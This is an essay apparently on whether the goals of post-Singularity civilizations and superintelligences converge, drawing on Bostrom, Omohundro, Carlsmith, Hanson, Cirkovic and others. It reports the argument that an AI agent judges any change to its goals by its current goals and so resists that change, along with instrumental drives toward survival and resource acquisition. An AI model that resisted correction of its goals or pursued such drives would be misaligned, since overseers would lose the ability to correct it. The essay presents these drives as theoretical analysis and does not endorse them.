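A mind made of software could change its goals by editing a file, whereas natural selection needs many generations to change what animals want. The goals that machines or uploads inherit are therefore only the ones a civilization starts with after its Singularity. Its rulers might protect those goals, which would preserve any existing differences between civilizations. They might instead let the goals drift, which might add to those differences, or revise the goals through reflection until they matched those of other civilizations.

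### Why an agent would protect its goals

In two papers from 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" unless something counteracted them, and that one of these would be a drive to protect their own goals. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", because people have good reasons to file their tax returns without feeling a drive to file them.

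Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips could change that goal to making staples. It has to decide before the change, so it judges the change by its current goal. It predicts that it would then make hardly any paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. The changed machine might be content, but the current machine gives no weight to that. The same argument applies to nearly any final goal that concerns the future. It does not apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent changes whenever it finds a better means.

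Bostrom considers the motive to preserve one's goals in some ways more basic than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself, switch bodies and swap memories may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something goes on pursuing its goals.

He lists four situations in which an agent might still change its final goals on purpose. If others can inspect its mind, it may make keeping its promises a final goal so that they trust it enough to make deals. If others care what its goals are, it may have reason to change them to please or frustrate those others. It may already want different goals, like an agent that wants to become compassionate. And part of its goal system may apply so rarely that it is not worth the resources needed to store it.

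In a footnote, Bostrom adds that an agent might treat its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. It could then decide to care about those agents, because its decision would be evidence that they had decided to care about it. But he points out that it could get the same benefit by acting as if it cared, without changing its goals.

In most of these cases, changing goals serves the old goals, so the exceptions do not refute the argument. They could still make civilizations a little more alike. For example, if many civilizations needed trading partners, many might add promise-keeping to their final goals. Otherwise, the argument implies that early differences last, so a mistake in training a civilization's first superintelligence could determine its goals a billion years later.

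An agent that wants to keep its goals may still lose them. If each redesign had a one in a thousand chance of altering the goals by mistake, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand redesigns and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. A machine could guard against such errors by keeping three copies of its goals and restoring any copy that differed from the other two. If the copies failed independently, two would fail in the same redesign only about three times in a million, and the goals would have a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving a thousand redesigns. But the copies would not help a machine that misunderstood what its goals meant in a new situation, because it would misread all three in the same way.

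People seem much less protective of their goals. Someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that we often let our values drift because we do not know exactly what they are. An agent can protect a goal only if it is definite enough to compare with alternatives, and evolved motives may not be that definite.

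### One mind, several ways to tidy it up

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts a paperclip machine, whose goal might be stored in one place in its code, with a human being, whose beliefs, habits and desires are hard to separate. He examines the popular view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would want, perhaps one who knew all the facts and had considered them carefully. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to a whole species. Carlsmith has been sympathetic to the view, but he doubts that it always gives a single answer.

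Carlsmith describes a character who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays a little each time she swaps her ticket for one she prefers, she can end up with her original ticket and less money. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would put New York first and Los Angeles last. But she could break the circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal puts a different city on top. A mind with ten unrelated circles like this could resolve them in 59,049 (3^10) different ways.

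Some of these choices matter a great deal. Another character thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no moral difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs. He could become callous about drowning children, start giving away much of his income, or decide that the cases differ morally after all. Carlsmith's character would take the last option, but someone with the same three beliefs might take the second, and the two would then run a galaxy very differently.

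More knowledge would settle the conflicts that come from factual mistakes, but not the rest if Hume was right that we cannot derive what to want from facts alone. The order in which a mind learns things may matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel with no false statements or errors of logic that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist cannot decide whether to read it by asking which outlook careful reflection supports, because the answer may depend on whether careful reflection includes reading the novel.

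Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants a world full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. It cannot explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, except to say that the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. He cannot tell whether the larger mind has discovered something precious or has simply become an alien.

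Carlsmith argues that asking an enormous mind whether its reflection went well is too easy a test, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. A reader of his essay proposed small steps instead, each approved by the previous self. This would make sudden brainwashing less likely, but many small changes can add up to a large one. In *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other whatever directions they take, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart.

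Drift may still have limits. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Whether drift makes civilizations less alike depends on which goals it changes. In the toy model, if reflection only reshuffles the 20 features that evolution leaves open, two civilizations will still differ on an average of 10. The average rises towards 50 only if reflection also changes the features that evolution fixed in every species. Two factions within one civilization have more room to diverge, because they might start out identical.

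### Black holes and suffering

Humans can already disagree about ultimate values as sharply as the aliens in fiction. In the 2009 comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, Richard Hollerith asked Yudkowsky to compare the Babyeaters with a superintelligence that wanted to pack all reachable matter into supermassive black holes. Yudkowsky said he would of course take the black holes, provided the machine simulated no conscious beings. This shocked Hollerith, who had never been able to imagine a more evil goal, since matter locked in such black holes could never become anything interesting again. He considered suffering unimportant because it is only a subjective experience and, like a bad cold, it passes.

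Anna Salamon, another participant, asked Yudkowsky whether reflection would remove this disagreement, and suggested three possibilities. First, Hollerith might change his mind under every reasonable interpretation of what it would mean for him to know more and think faster. Second, there might be some reasonable interpretation under which all normal humans would come to accept something close to Hollerith's goal. Third, the views of two fairly normal people, each extrapolated in some reasonable way, might end up as far apart as Hollerith's and Yudkowsky's seemed to be.

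Yudkowsky thought the word "every" made the first condition very strong. He gave a 95 per cent probability that a substantial fraction of the reasonable interpretations would change Hollerith's mind, and perhaps 80 per cent that most would. He thought Hollerith must have reached his view through an unusual series of beliefs that could easily have gone another way, so he considered the second possibility negligible and was left with the third.

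Salamon took Hollerith's goal more seriously. He seemed to want a goal that was not arbitrary, and she gave about a 10 per cent chance that, if such a goal exists, some reasonable method of reflection would lead 95 per cent of humans to it. A commenter objected that wanting to avoid arbitrariness is itself rather arbitrary. Hollerith answered that he was looking for simplicity, and that preferring it was no more unstable than preferring simple theories in science.

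Hollerith also thought it absurd to make up such numbers, because readers would mistake them for precise thinking. He wanted to hear what would cause someone to adopt or abandon his values. Salamon replied that numbers make it easier for others to find mistakes. The percentages are only guesses about one man. Yudkowsky expected reflection to change Hollerith's mind, but thought the outcome could depend on the method of reflection. If two reasonable methods can lead the same person to opposite views about black holes, two civilizations with the same founding motives might also reach opposite views.

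### Could reflection lead everyone to the same goals?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, distant civilizations might discover the same moral truths through reflection, just as they discover the same prime numbers. Parfit hoped for a similar convergence among humans. In *On What Matters* (2011), he suggested that people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without distortion would have similar moral beliefs.

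Civilizations with similar beliefs could still have different goals, because a paperclip machine that learned all moral truths might still have no motivation to act on them. It would then keep making paperclips, even if Parfit were right that it had a reason to stop.

When a crew member in the novella asks whether humans could persuade the Babyeaters that eating children is wrong, the expert on alien minds warns that succeeding might be a bad idea. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to believe they had done something so terrible, they would hunt one another to extinction. Even after agreeing that the killing was wrong, humans and Babyeaters would disagree about what to do next.

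Carlsmith adds that even if all of someone's idealized selves agreed, that person would not have to follow them. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self and aim to become someone else.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls a goal like filling the universe with paperclips "out of sync with the Cosmos", because an intelligent system that developed in close coordination with the rest of the universe would be very unlikely to arrive at it. He admits that this definition is imprecise. He could mean that paperclip machines would be bad at surviving and copying themselves, which is a claim about competition, or that they would come to see their goal as not worth pursuing, which contradicts the argument for goal preservation.

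One of Goertzel's defenders chose the second interpretation and argued that a machine able to examine every part of itself would ask what its goal was for, find no purpose in paperclips and choose something better. Until then, it would multiply the number of paperclips by the probability that wanting paperclips was correct. A critic replied that being unsure how the world works is very different from being unsure what one wants. To doubt its goal, the machine would need a standard for judging whether goals are correct, and its designers would have to get that standard right. Without one, it could justify its goal in a circle, since wanting paperclips leads to more paperclips, which it considers good. A mind that valued the opposite of everything we value could justify itself in the same way.

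The defender has a better case for the kind of machine Goertzel wants to build, in which many processes, each with its own goals, evaluate one another. Such a machine might well revise its goals. But it would resemble Carlsmith's tangled human, and there might again be thousands of ways to sort out its goals.

A participant in another online debate made a narrower claim, agreeing that AI systems would not automatically come to share human values but thinking that the reflective goals of all evolved agents would cohere. Part of the reasoning was that patience should eventually prevail in evolved minds, which often treat the future inconsistently. Someone might take £60 today over £100 tomorrow, yet prefer £100 in eleven days to £60 in ten. The patient part of such a mind can exploit this inconsistency by giving the impatient part small rewards now in exchange for control later.

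This might make evolved species more alike in how they plan, but, as a critic pointed out, it does not determine their goals. For example, a patient Babyeater would plan carefully to ensure that parents were still eating their children in a million years.

### The *Better Futures* essays

In *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay in the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would discover what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They think this is unlikely, because it would require many people who want to do whatever is best and who would change their plans if they learned that something else was better. They argue that most people today just want more of the things they like.

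They do not think existing moral agreement is strong evidence of future convergence, because some of it comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church accepted polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies or make trade easier, and these advantages could disappear once machines do all the work. Some moral progress happened because mistreated people protested, but chickens cannot protest, and designers could make digital servants that never complain.

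Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore the advice they get. For example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner may suspect that countless years of reflection would show that the money should go to strangers, and buy the present anyway.

Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that we should doubt convergence whether or not moral realism is true. If moral realism is true, the correct morality would probably seem weird or even alien to most people. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people may avoid learning what morality requires, and if they don't, people may learn the truth and carry on as before.

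If moral realism is false, there is no independent moral truth for people to converge on, and reflection leaves many questions open. For example, two people who both decide to create as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare agreement on such questions to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack, and they think shared human preferences are far too weak to produce it.

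Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that almost nobody would agree with anybody, or that a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AIs would all agree, than that humans would eventually agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs, as many people expect. They reason that anything strong enough to bring humans together on such exact questions is probably something about the world itself, which would affect aliens as well. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or having a good experience might incline any being to believe that it is good.

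They recommend acting mainly as if broad agreement were possible, largely because they think we could do more good in that case. This recommendation does not make broad agreement any more likely, and they give no probability for convergence. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from less than 1 per cent, but this estimate also accounts for trade between people with different values.

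Their case against the middle possibility depends on the idea that small differences in values make outcomes much worse. Exact agreement matters less to someone whose values are more like the sum of square roots. That person could reasonably expect humans to agree closely enough with one another and still fear high regret if aliens were in charge.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, a reader argued that self-modification and evolutionary pressures would make our descendants so unlike us that we should expect the future to be neutral overall. Moorhouse replied that there are coherent ways to be more hopeful. We might trust our descendants to discover what is ultimately valuable, or we might care mainly about our own corner of the universe and expect the rest to avoid atrocities. He thought these views might be harder to defend than they first seem, but not hopeless.

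He also contrasted people who want the future to keep recognisably human values with people who think a great future must have radically different ones. The first group has a reason to fix a civilization's goals early, and the second has a reason to keep them open.

Another reader of the series compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and thought we should improve the ship and be content with a very good region even if it is not the best. If every civilization followed this advice, they might settle in different regions, depending on where they started. Their goals could remain different even if they all agreed that a better region existed.

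One side of *Dialogue*, a 2026 debate about whether goodness is a natural concept that minds might discover, argues that neither humans nor language models have found it yet. It says our moral judgment works best close to ordinary experience and fails badly outside it. If we had discovered goodness, we should know, for instance, what a being with power over all others ought to do. Far more capable minds might find what humans have missed, so our failure is only weak evidence against convergence. But if this side is right, agreement about everyday cases gives little reason to expect agreement about how to use a galaxy.

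Even minds that would eventually agree need time to reflect first. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that early decisions could rule out the best futures before anyone knows what they are. This is more likely if minds preserve their goals. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will not spend a million years asking what is good unless that helps it make paperclips. Two species that would have reached the same goals after long reflection may therefore never do so if one of them first builds a machine that protects the goals it already has.

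## What competition selects for

A machine that preserves its goals perfectly may still lose its territory to a rival with different goals. Competition can therefore change a civilization's goals even if none of its members change their own, because members with some goals leave more successors than members with others. If the same goals won on every world, civilizations that started with very different goals would become more alike.

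### Empires and city-states

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) argues that many enthusiasts for a posthuman future are inconsistent. They explain human motives by natural selection and expect our descendants to be uploads or robots, yet they assume these descendants will pursue the same Darwinian aims with better tools. People spread over the Earth partly because natural selection favors species that fill every available niche. Uploads have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect, and they can copy themselves easily. If these biological pressures caused expansion, Ćirković argues, most of the motive for it disappears without them.

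He describes two toy models, which he admits are extreme. In the Empire-State model, a civilization faces only soft limits to growth. It spreads from star to star, uses the resources of a huge volume of space and keeps increasing its population. In the City-State model, the limits are hard, and the civilization imposes some of them on itself. It stays in its own planetary system, perhaps fetching materials from neighbouring ones, and tries to use what it has as efficiently as possible, above all for computation.

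Ćirković thinks that growing beyond some critical size would make a civilization less efficient, partly because signals would take so long to cross it. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a reply to a question sent there would take about eight and a half years to arrive. An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience that wait as about 8,500 years, so a mind spread over several stars could hardly hold a single train of thought.

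A city-state would also have less need to expand than we might suppose. Fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković points out that the gravity of the dead star's remnant holds at least ten times as much. A careful civilization could therefore live at home long after its sun had burned out. It would still watch the galaxy closely with telescopes and tiny probes, as Greek city-states kept scouts abroad.

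Ćirković also argues that conquest is expensive, and he reads the history of European colonies as showing that the costs outweighed the benefits. Colonists would destroy or contaminate living worlds, and a civilization with huge forces for conquest might turn them against its own citizens. Finally, astronomers have found no galactic empires, although the typical Earth-like planet in our galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than ours. City-states would be much harder to see, because they would avoid wasting energy as stray light. Ćirković treats the absence of visible empires as only weak support, since there may be no other civilizations at all.

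The two models describe how a civilization behaves but leave its final goals mostly open. A city-state could devote its computers to mathematics, to happy lives or to cataloguing its beaches. But Ćirković suggests that something like Dick's Intelligence Principle, a general drive to improve knowledge and intelligence, might replace the evolved motives. That would make civilizations more alike, since their different evolved motives would give way to the same drive.

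### Selection without DNA

Ćirković illustrated his case with the uploads in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who copy themselves freely and feel no biological urges. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Biting Evolution Bullets* (2008) that "there can be genes without DNA, and selection pressure without violence or great expense." He also argued that selection would not necessarily be absent just because a novelist did not mention it.

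Suppose a city contains a million uploads, and one in a thousand likes to send copies of herself to other stars. The rest are content not to copy themselves. Nobody is harmed and nothing is scarce. If each traveller and each of her copies makes one more copy per century, the thousand travellers become 1,024,000 after ten centuries and outnumber everyone else. The taste for travel has spread without any resident changing her mind.

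Hanson also thought Ćirković had noted that some other kind of evolution might take over, without calculating what it would produce. Ćirković had mentioned genetic drift, in which traits spread by luck, and Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired. But acquired traits can also help their owners leave more copies, so Lamarckian inheritance would not end selection. As for the city-state, Hanson knew of "no selection calculation suggesting a central computing imperative." Ćirković had replaced one confident prediction about what posthumans would want with another, rather than leaving the question open.

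In an essay on humanity's descendants a million years from now, Hanson gave his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of fitting at least 5 per cent of those descendants.

*Transcend Or Die*, a follow-up post on the same blog, puts the point in numbers. Suppose an old, wise civilization persuades or kills 99 per cent of the expansionists. If there were N of them at first, the number after t doublings is

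0.01 × N × 2^t

This equals N again when 2^t = 100, so

t = log₂ 100 = ln 100 / ln 2 ≈ 4.605 / 0.693 ≈ 6.64

With one doubling per century, the expansionists would recover in about 660 years. Even if only one in a million survived, they would need only about 20 doublings, or 2,000 years. The post concludes that a galaxy could be entirely postbiological only if someone forced every young race to give up expansion or die. The enforcers might have to expand to get the resources for this, which would defeat the purpose.

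The logarithm is correct only if expansionists keep doubling at a fixed rate, which they cannot do for long if nothing travels faster than light. The volume of a sphere of colonies whose edge moves at a constant speed grows as the cube of its age. A remnant with 1 per cent of its old volume must therefore become 4.6 times as wide to regain the rest. If it took a million years to reach that reduced size, it needs another 3.6 million. The expansionists still recover, but much more slowly than they would by doubling at a fixed rate.

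The calculation also assumes that the descendants of expansionists remain expansionists. If a fraction c of them settles down during each doubling period, their numbers grow by a factor of 2(1 − c) instead of 2. Recovery from 1 per cent then takes almost ten periods if c is 20 per cent, and the expansionists die out if c is above 50 per cent. Ćirković might reply that old civilizations nearly always settle down, but lineages probably differ in how readily they do so, and those least inclined to settle would then come to dominate. His argument would be stronger if a whole civilization were a single mind, a possibility he mentions, because selection would then have no population within it to act on.

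### What the winners may still want

Even if expansionists win, they need not value expansion for its own sake. A thought experiment from 2012 compares two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts might seem bound to take nearly everything, since the Eudaimonians stop to build homes.

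But the Eudaimonians can put off building until the race is over. Until then, they can race outwards just as the Locusts do, because more territory means more happy lives later. Their probes have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but these might add only one part in a billion to the enormous store of technical and astronomical information a probe already needs. Memory is also a small part of a probe that carries engines, fuel, shielding and factories, so the extra load might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.

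While the Locusts travel 10,000,000,000 light-years, the Eudaimonians would then travel 9,999,999,999.99. The gap of a hundredth of a light-year is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Collisions with dust or an unlucky distance between stars would matter more.

This result depends on the number of reachable galaxies being finite. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years, which is too short a distance for a speed advantage of a trillionth to add up. If unclaimed galaxies went on forever, even that advantage would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would get far enough ahead to surround the slower ones.

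Hanson accepted that patient colonizers could keep a large share of the resources if they competed as hard as everyone else until they were too far behind the frontier to affect it, but he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that engineers can program self-control into a probe, which is easier than finding a person that patient.

If the argument works, competition determines what colonizers do during the race but barely limits what they can want afterwards. Paperclip makers could be as patient as Eudaimonians. Civilizations would lose if they wanted their rewards immediately, were satisfied with one planet, or objected to expansion as such. This narrows the range of goals a little. In the toy model, evolution leaves 20 features open. If competition fixes two of them, patience and ambition, the average difference between two civilizations falls from 10 features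 to 9.

Regret would also remain high. If the Eudaimonians and the Locusts split the reachable universe evenly, the Eudaimonians would lose about half of the value they could have had alone, assuming that value to them is proportional to territory.

### When a goal becomes a handicap

A civilization cannot postpone some of its goals until the race is over. A civilization that refuses to build factories on living worlds gives up those worlds during the race. One that insists on conscious, contented workers has to spend more resources on them than its rivals spend on machinery.

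How far such scruples set a civilization back depends on how long the contest lasts. Suppose a Locust civilization reinvests all its income and doubles in size each century, while a rival that starts at the same size spends part of its income on things that do nothing for growth. The table shows how many times larger than the rival the Locusts become. It stops at 266 doublings because the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and a population that began as a single atom would have used them all by then.

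| Share of income the rival spends on its values | 10 doublings | 100 doublings | 266 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.05 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 per cent | 1.7 | 169 | about 840,000 |

In a contest of this kind, a civilization can keep scruples that use few resources however long the contest lasts, but scruples that use many are ruinous unless growth ends early. A contest could also continue after growth has stopped, if the parties have to fight over what they hold. If attack is easier than defence, every civilization must keep devoting resources to weapons, and those that use them for anything else risk being conquered. If defence is easier, as it might be because of the distances between stars, each could keep its territory and do as it liked there. One participant in a later debate guessed that doing nothing about locust-like competitors would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the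 future's expected value, but agreed that serious precautions would be necessary if defence did not have a sufficient advantage.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two bleak outcomes. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to specialized modules, until an efficient economy runs with nobody conscious in it. In the other, minds that do nothing but work replace minds that also enjoy art, play and company. These activities may have helped our ancestors impress mates and allies, but they might not be worth the time and resources they take in an economy of software.

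Carlsmith took up the same worry in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. He separated several versions of the problem and looked for the hardest one, in which good values have built-in disadvantages. This version would remain even if machines shared their makers' goals perfectly, because the disadvantages would come from the goals themselves. Good values would have to compete with a value system that seeks growth and power for their own sake and can therefore devote all its resources to them.

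The patient strategy also fails if goals change on the way. A civilization that plans to be happy in ten billion years must ensure that its distant colonies still want that then. Backup copies can guard against accidental changes, but deliberate ones are harder to prevent, because a colony intelligent enough to conquer a star system may also be able to reconsider its instructions. If a few colonies drop the plan and keep expanding, their descendants gain an advantage wherever the others have already stopped to build, unless the builders can defend themselves.

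### How a singleton would stop selection

Selection needs several lineages that differ in ways they pass on to their copies. A singleton could remove those differences or prevent them from affecting who reproduces. Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps all colonists close to a standard personality for a million years. Each colonist would help stop its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self from departing from it. The standard personality would then determine how colonization went, even if another personality would have spread faster.

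The opportunity to set this up might not last. According to Hanson, the crucial period begins when competitive colonization of other stars becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, its government can send better ships after any rebels. If rebels leave at half the speed of light and the government's ships follow a century later at nine tenths of it, the ships catch up 125 years after setting out. If the rebels travel at nine tenths of the speed of light with the same head start and the pursuers manage 99 per cent, the chase takes a thousand years and covers 990 light-years. If both have reached the same top speed, the pursuers never catch up. Once enough colonists with different personalities are leaving fast enough, no central authority can regain control of them.

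Hanson therefore thought Ćirković had the politics "exactly backward". Ćirković feared that an expanding empire would tempt its rulers into tyranny and hoped a contented city-state would avoid this. But somebody has to stop the minority who want to leave, and that might take a very strong and lasting government. Hanson thought the risk of tyranny might be worth taking to prevent a wasteful rush for the stars, but he was far from sure. In *Earth A Status Report*, he accepts that evolution will keep changing his descendants, "including as needed their values". Someone who accepts this has less reason to want a singleton.

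A world government could keep competition from deciding a civilization's future, and so might strong agreements between many powers or a large advantage for defenders. Without any of these, it is hard to see what would stop competition from shaping the civilization's values in the long run. A defensive advantage preserves many goal systems side by side, while a world government preserves one, or whatever compromise its founders reached.

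Singletons would reduce the variety of goals within civilizations but preserve it between them. A singleton has no internal rivals to punish it for an odd or resource-intensive goal, so it could keep a goal that came from an accident of training or the quirks of a few founders. If every civilization formed a singleton soon after its Singularity, competition would do little to make their goals converge until they met. Even then, selection would act on only a handful of competitors, and it might have almost no effect if they made peace.

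### The civilizations that others meet

In 2021 Hanson and three colleagues published a model of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand steadily, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Quiet civilizations stay small and are hard to see. The model's three parameters are how often grabby civilizations arise, how steeply their chance of arising increases with time, and how fast they expand.

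If grabby civilizations spread at high speed, that would help explain why we do not see them. When one starts a billion light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light, its light arrives a billion years before its colonists do. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the gap is only about 110 million years. By cosmic standards, such a fast civilization would soon reach most places that can see it. An empty sky is therefore weaker evidence for city-states than Ćirković's argument suggests.

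The model also shows that the civilizations others meet could be very unlike the typical one. If 999 civilizations out of a thousand stay at home with one star each and the other settles a million, a traveller who visits a random inhabited star has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding the expanding civilization. Ćirković could therefore be right about most civilizations even if Hanson is right about nearly all inhabited space.

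The civilizations an observer met would all have goals compatible with rapid expansion, so the observer could not reliably infer from them what most civilizations want. If the argument for patient colonizers is correct, the goals of those they met could still include happiness, paperclips and eating children.

### Does selection refute orthogonality?

Some writers think that competition determines final goals as well, and they use this to argue against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a strong form of the thesis, on which creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. If aliens offered us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip, we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many of them. On the strong form, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own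 sake would have no special difficulty either.

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post, compares giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person may keep the pencil upright for a while, but eventually a puff of wind knocks it over, and it never rights itself. A machine that makes useless paperclips is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't, so the post predicts that machines that are simply good at existing will displace it.

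A more careful version appeared in April 2026 in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay by a user called lumpenspace. The essay grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that superintelligence need not be kind to anyone, but it denies that a mind which keeps improving itself under competition would keep a simple goal left over from its training. "Paperclip" is a rough, human-sized idea, and a mind that kept revising its understanding of physics would have to keep translating it into new terms. The mind would also have to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive. Rivals that valued intelligence and freedom of action directly would have neither disadvantage. The essay concludes that if goals converge on anything, they converge on increasing intelligence itself.

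Critics replied that the orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and one called the idea that every goal is equally likely to result from competition "trivially false". Their reply defends the thesis but does not establish which goals competition would favour.

The essay also suggests that a mind able to conquer its rivals would notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter pointed out that people already know their values are accidents of evolution and care about them anyway. The argument therefore has to rest on the competitive disadvantage of having a distant purpose, which the essay does not estimate. Hanson's complaint about Ćirković, that there is no selection calculation, applies here too. In the thought experiment about colonizers, a distant purpose reduces speed by roughly a trillionth. Repeated translation might slow a colonizer more than storing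 a few instructions does, but it would have to slow it far more to decide a finite race.

Other commenters doubted that selection favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so selection also works against minds that think more than they need to. Ants are very successful without being clever, and small programs that replicate quickly and copy useful parts from one another might overwhelm a more intelligent rival by their numbers. In a universe with a fixed stock of energy and no more discoveries to make, the winners could be the simplest probes able to replicate. Defenders of intelligence answered that it makes up for the energy it uses by finding new resources. Humans could ruin the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt, and in a war between stars a good strategy might beat a larger number of probes. Both sides may be right, since intelligence could win while there is still much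 to discover and simple probes that use little energy could win after that.

The essay accepts that the strongest objection is a singleton, a machine with a simple goal that wins once and then suppresses all competition. It replies that ruling a galaxy never becomes easy, because the ruler has to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it cannot fully predict, all of which reward greater intelligence. Rome and the British Empire each dominated their world and later broke up. But those empires had mortal rulers who could not copy their officials exactly or inspect their minds, and a singleton made of software might do both. Even if it had to become more intelligent to survive, it could want that intelligence only to serve its original goal, such as making paperclips.

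The author also says it would count against the theory if, for example, increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changed, or if agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursued intelligence. Researchers could test small versions of these claims, though competition between programs on one planet might not resemble competition across galaxies.

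Even if the theory is right and every surviving civilization comes to value intelligence above all else, they might still disagree, because, as another critic observed, there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent. Mathematics alone has more branches than anyone could explore. One civilization might want to turn its galaxy into a single mind proving theorems about whole numbers, while another might want a trillion separate minds exploring different kinds of geometry. If each thought the other's project was a waste of matter, their regret could be close to 100 per cent.

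## Shared means, bargains and common norms

Civilizations with different final goals may act alike because they need the same means, and they may also strike bargains or accept common rules. For example, a civilization that wants to prove theorems about whole numbers and one that wants to explore geometry would both build enormous computers. Astronomers who could see only the computers might conclude that the two wanted the same thing.

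### Why unlike goals call for the same means

Bostrom calls the first of these possibilities instrumental convergence. He argues that some instrumental goals would help an agent reach almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Besides stable goals, his examples are survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

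Consider two civilizations that do not value survival for its own sake. The Calculators want to compute as many digits of pi as possible, and the Gardeners want only to keep the forests of their home planet alive. Suppose the forests have a 90 per cent chance of lasting another million years if the Gardeners are there to deflect asteroids, and 20 per cent if they are not. The Gardeners then have a strong reason to survive. So do the Calculators, because few new digits will be computed once they are gone.

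The Calculators can also use every star they reach, since more energy lets them compute more digits. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares about a single small region could use distant matter to defend it, so the Gardeners could have a use for other star systems even though they seem to need only one planet. If each system they fortified halved the remaining danger to their forests, the tenth would remove only about a thousandth of the original danger. That reduction might still justify fortifying the tenth, because a civilization that can build one self-copying probe can colonize much of the universe with little more than the resources needed for the first launch. Similarly, a machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count for as long as it had no better use for its resources.

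Bostrom allows many exceptions. Intelligence uses resources. For example, a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock and no longer needs to swim. A world government might avoid technologies that would help rebels. A civilization that starts late may find that others have taken all the stars. Bostrom also says that powerful rivals complicate these reasons in ways nobody fully understands.

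### Hidden watchers

Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* applies instrumental convergence to civilizations that have rivals. Lane assumes that an extraterrestrial civilization would be much older than ours, able to act as a unit and able to travel between stars. He thinks we can know nothing about its ultimate goals, but that they probably wouldn't affect us unless they concerned less advanced civilizations. He therefore considers only survival and resources.

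Such a civilization could deflect asteroids and leave a dying star, so the worst remaining threats would come from other civilizations. Lane also expects it to find materials more easily at home than around other stars. Information is much easier to transport, and a living planet is full of things that nobody elsewhere has thought of. George de Mestral, for example, invented Velcro after burdock seeds stuck to his socks. Lane predicts that the civilization would hide its location and send probes to study planets with complex life. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, the probes could spread through the galaxy's disc in about five million years. They would collect information from each planet until its inhabitants became too dangerous, and then destroy those inhabitants.

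Lane takes the case for destruction from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares civilizations to hunters who shoot any other hunter they find. A radio signal from 100 light-years away is a century old when it arrives, and a weapon would need at least another century to reach the sender, so whoever detected the signal would have to guess what a young civilization could build in 200 years. Lane doubts that they would feel empathy for unrelated organisms. He also doubts that the two sides could build trust by repaying good with good and harm with harm, since neither might understand what the other's actions meant.

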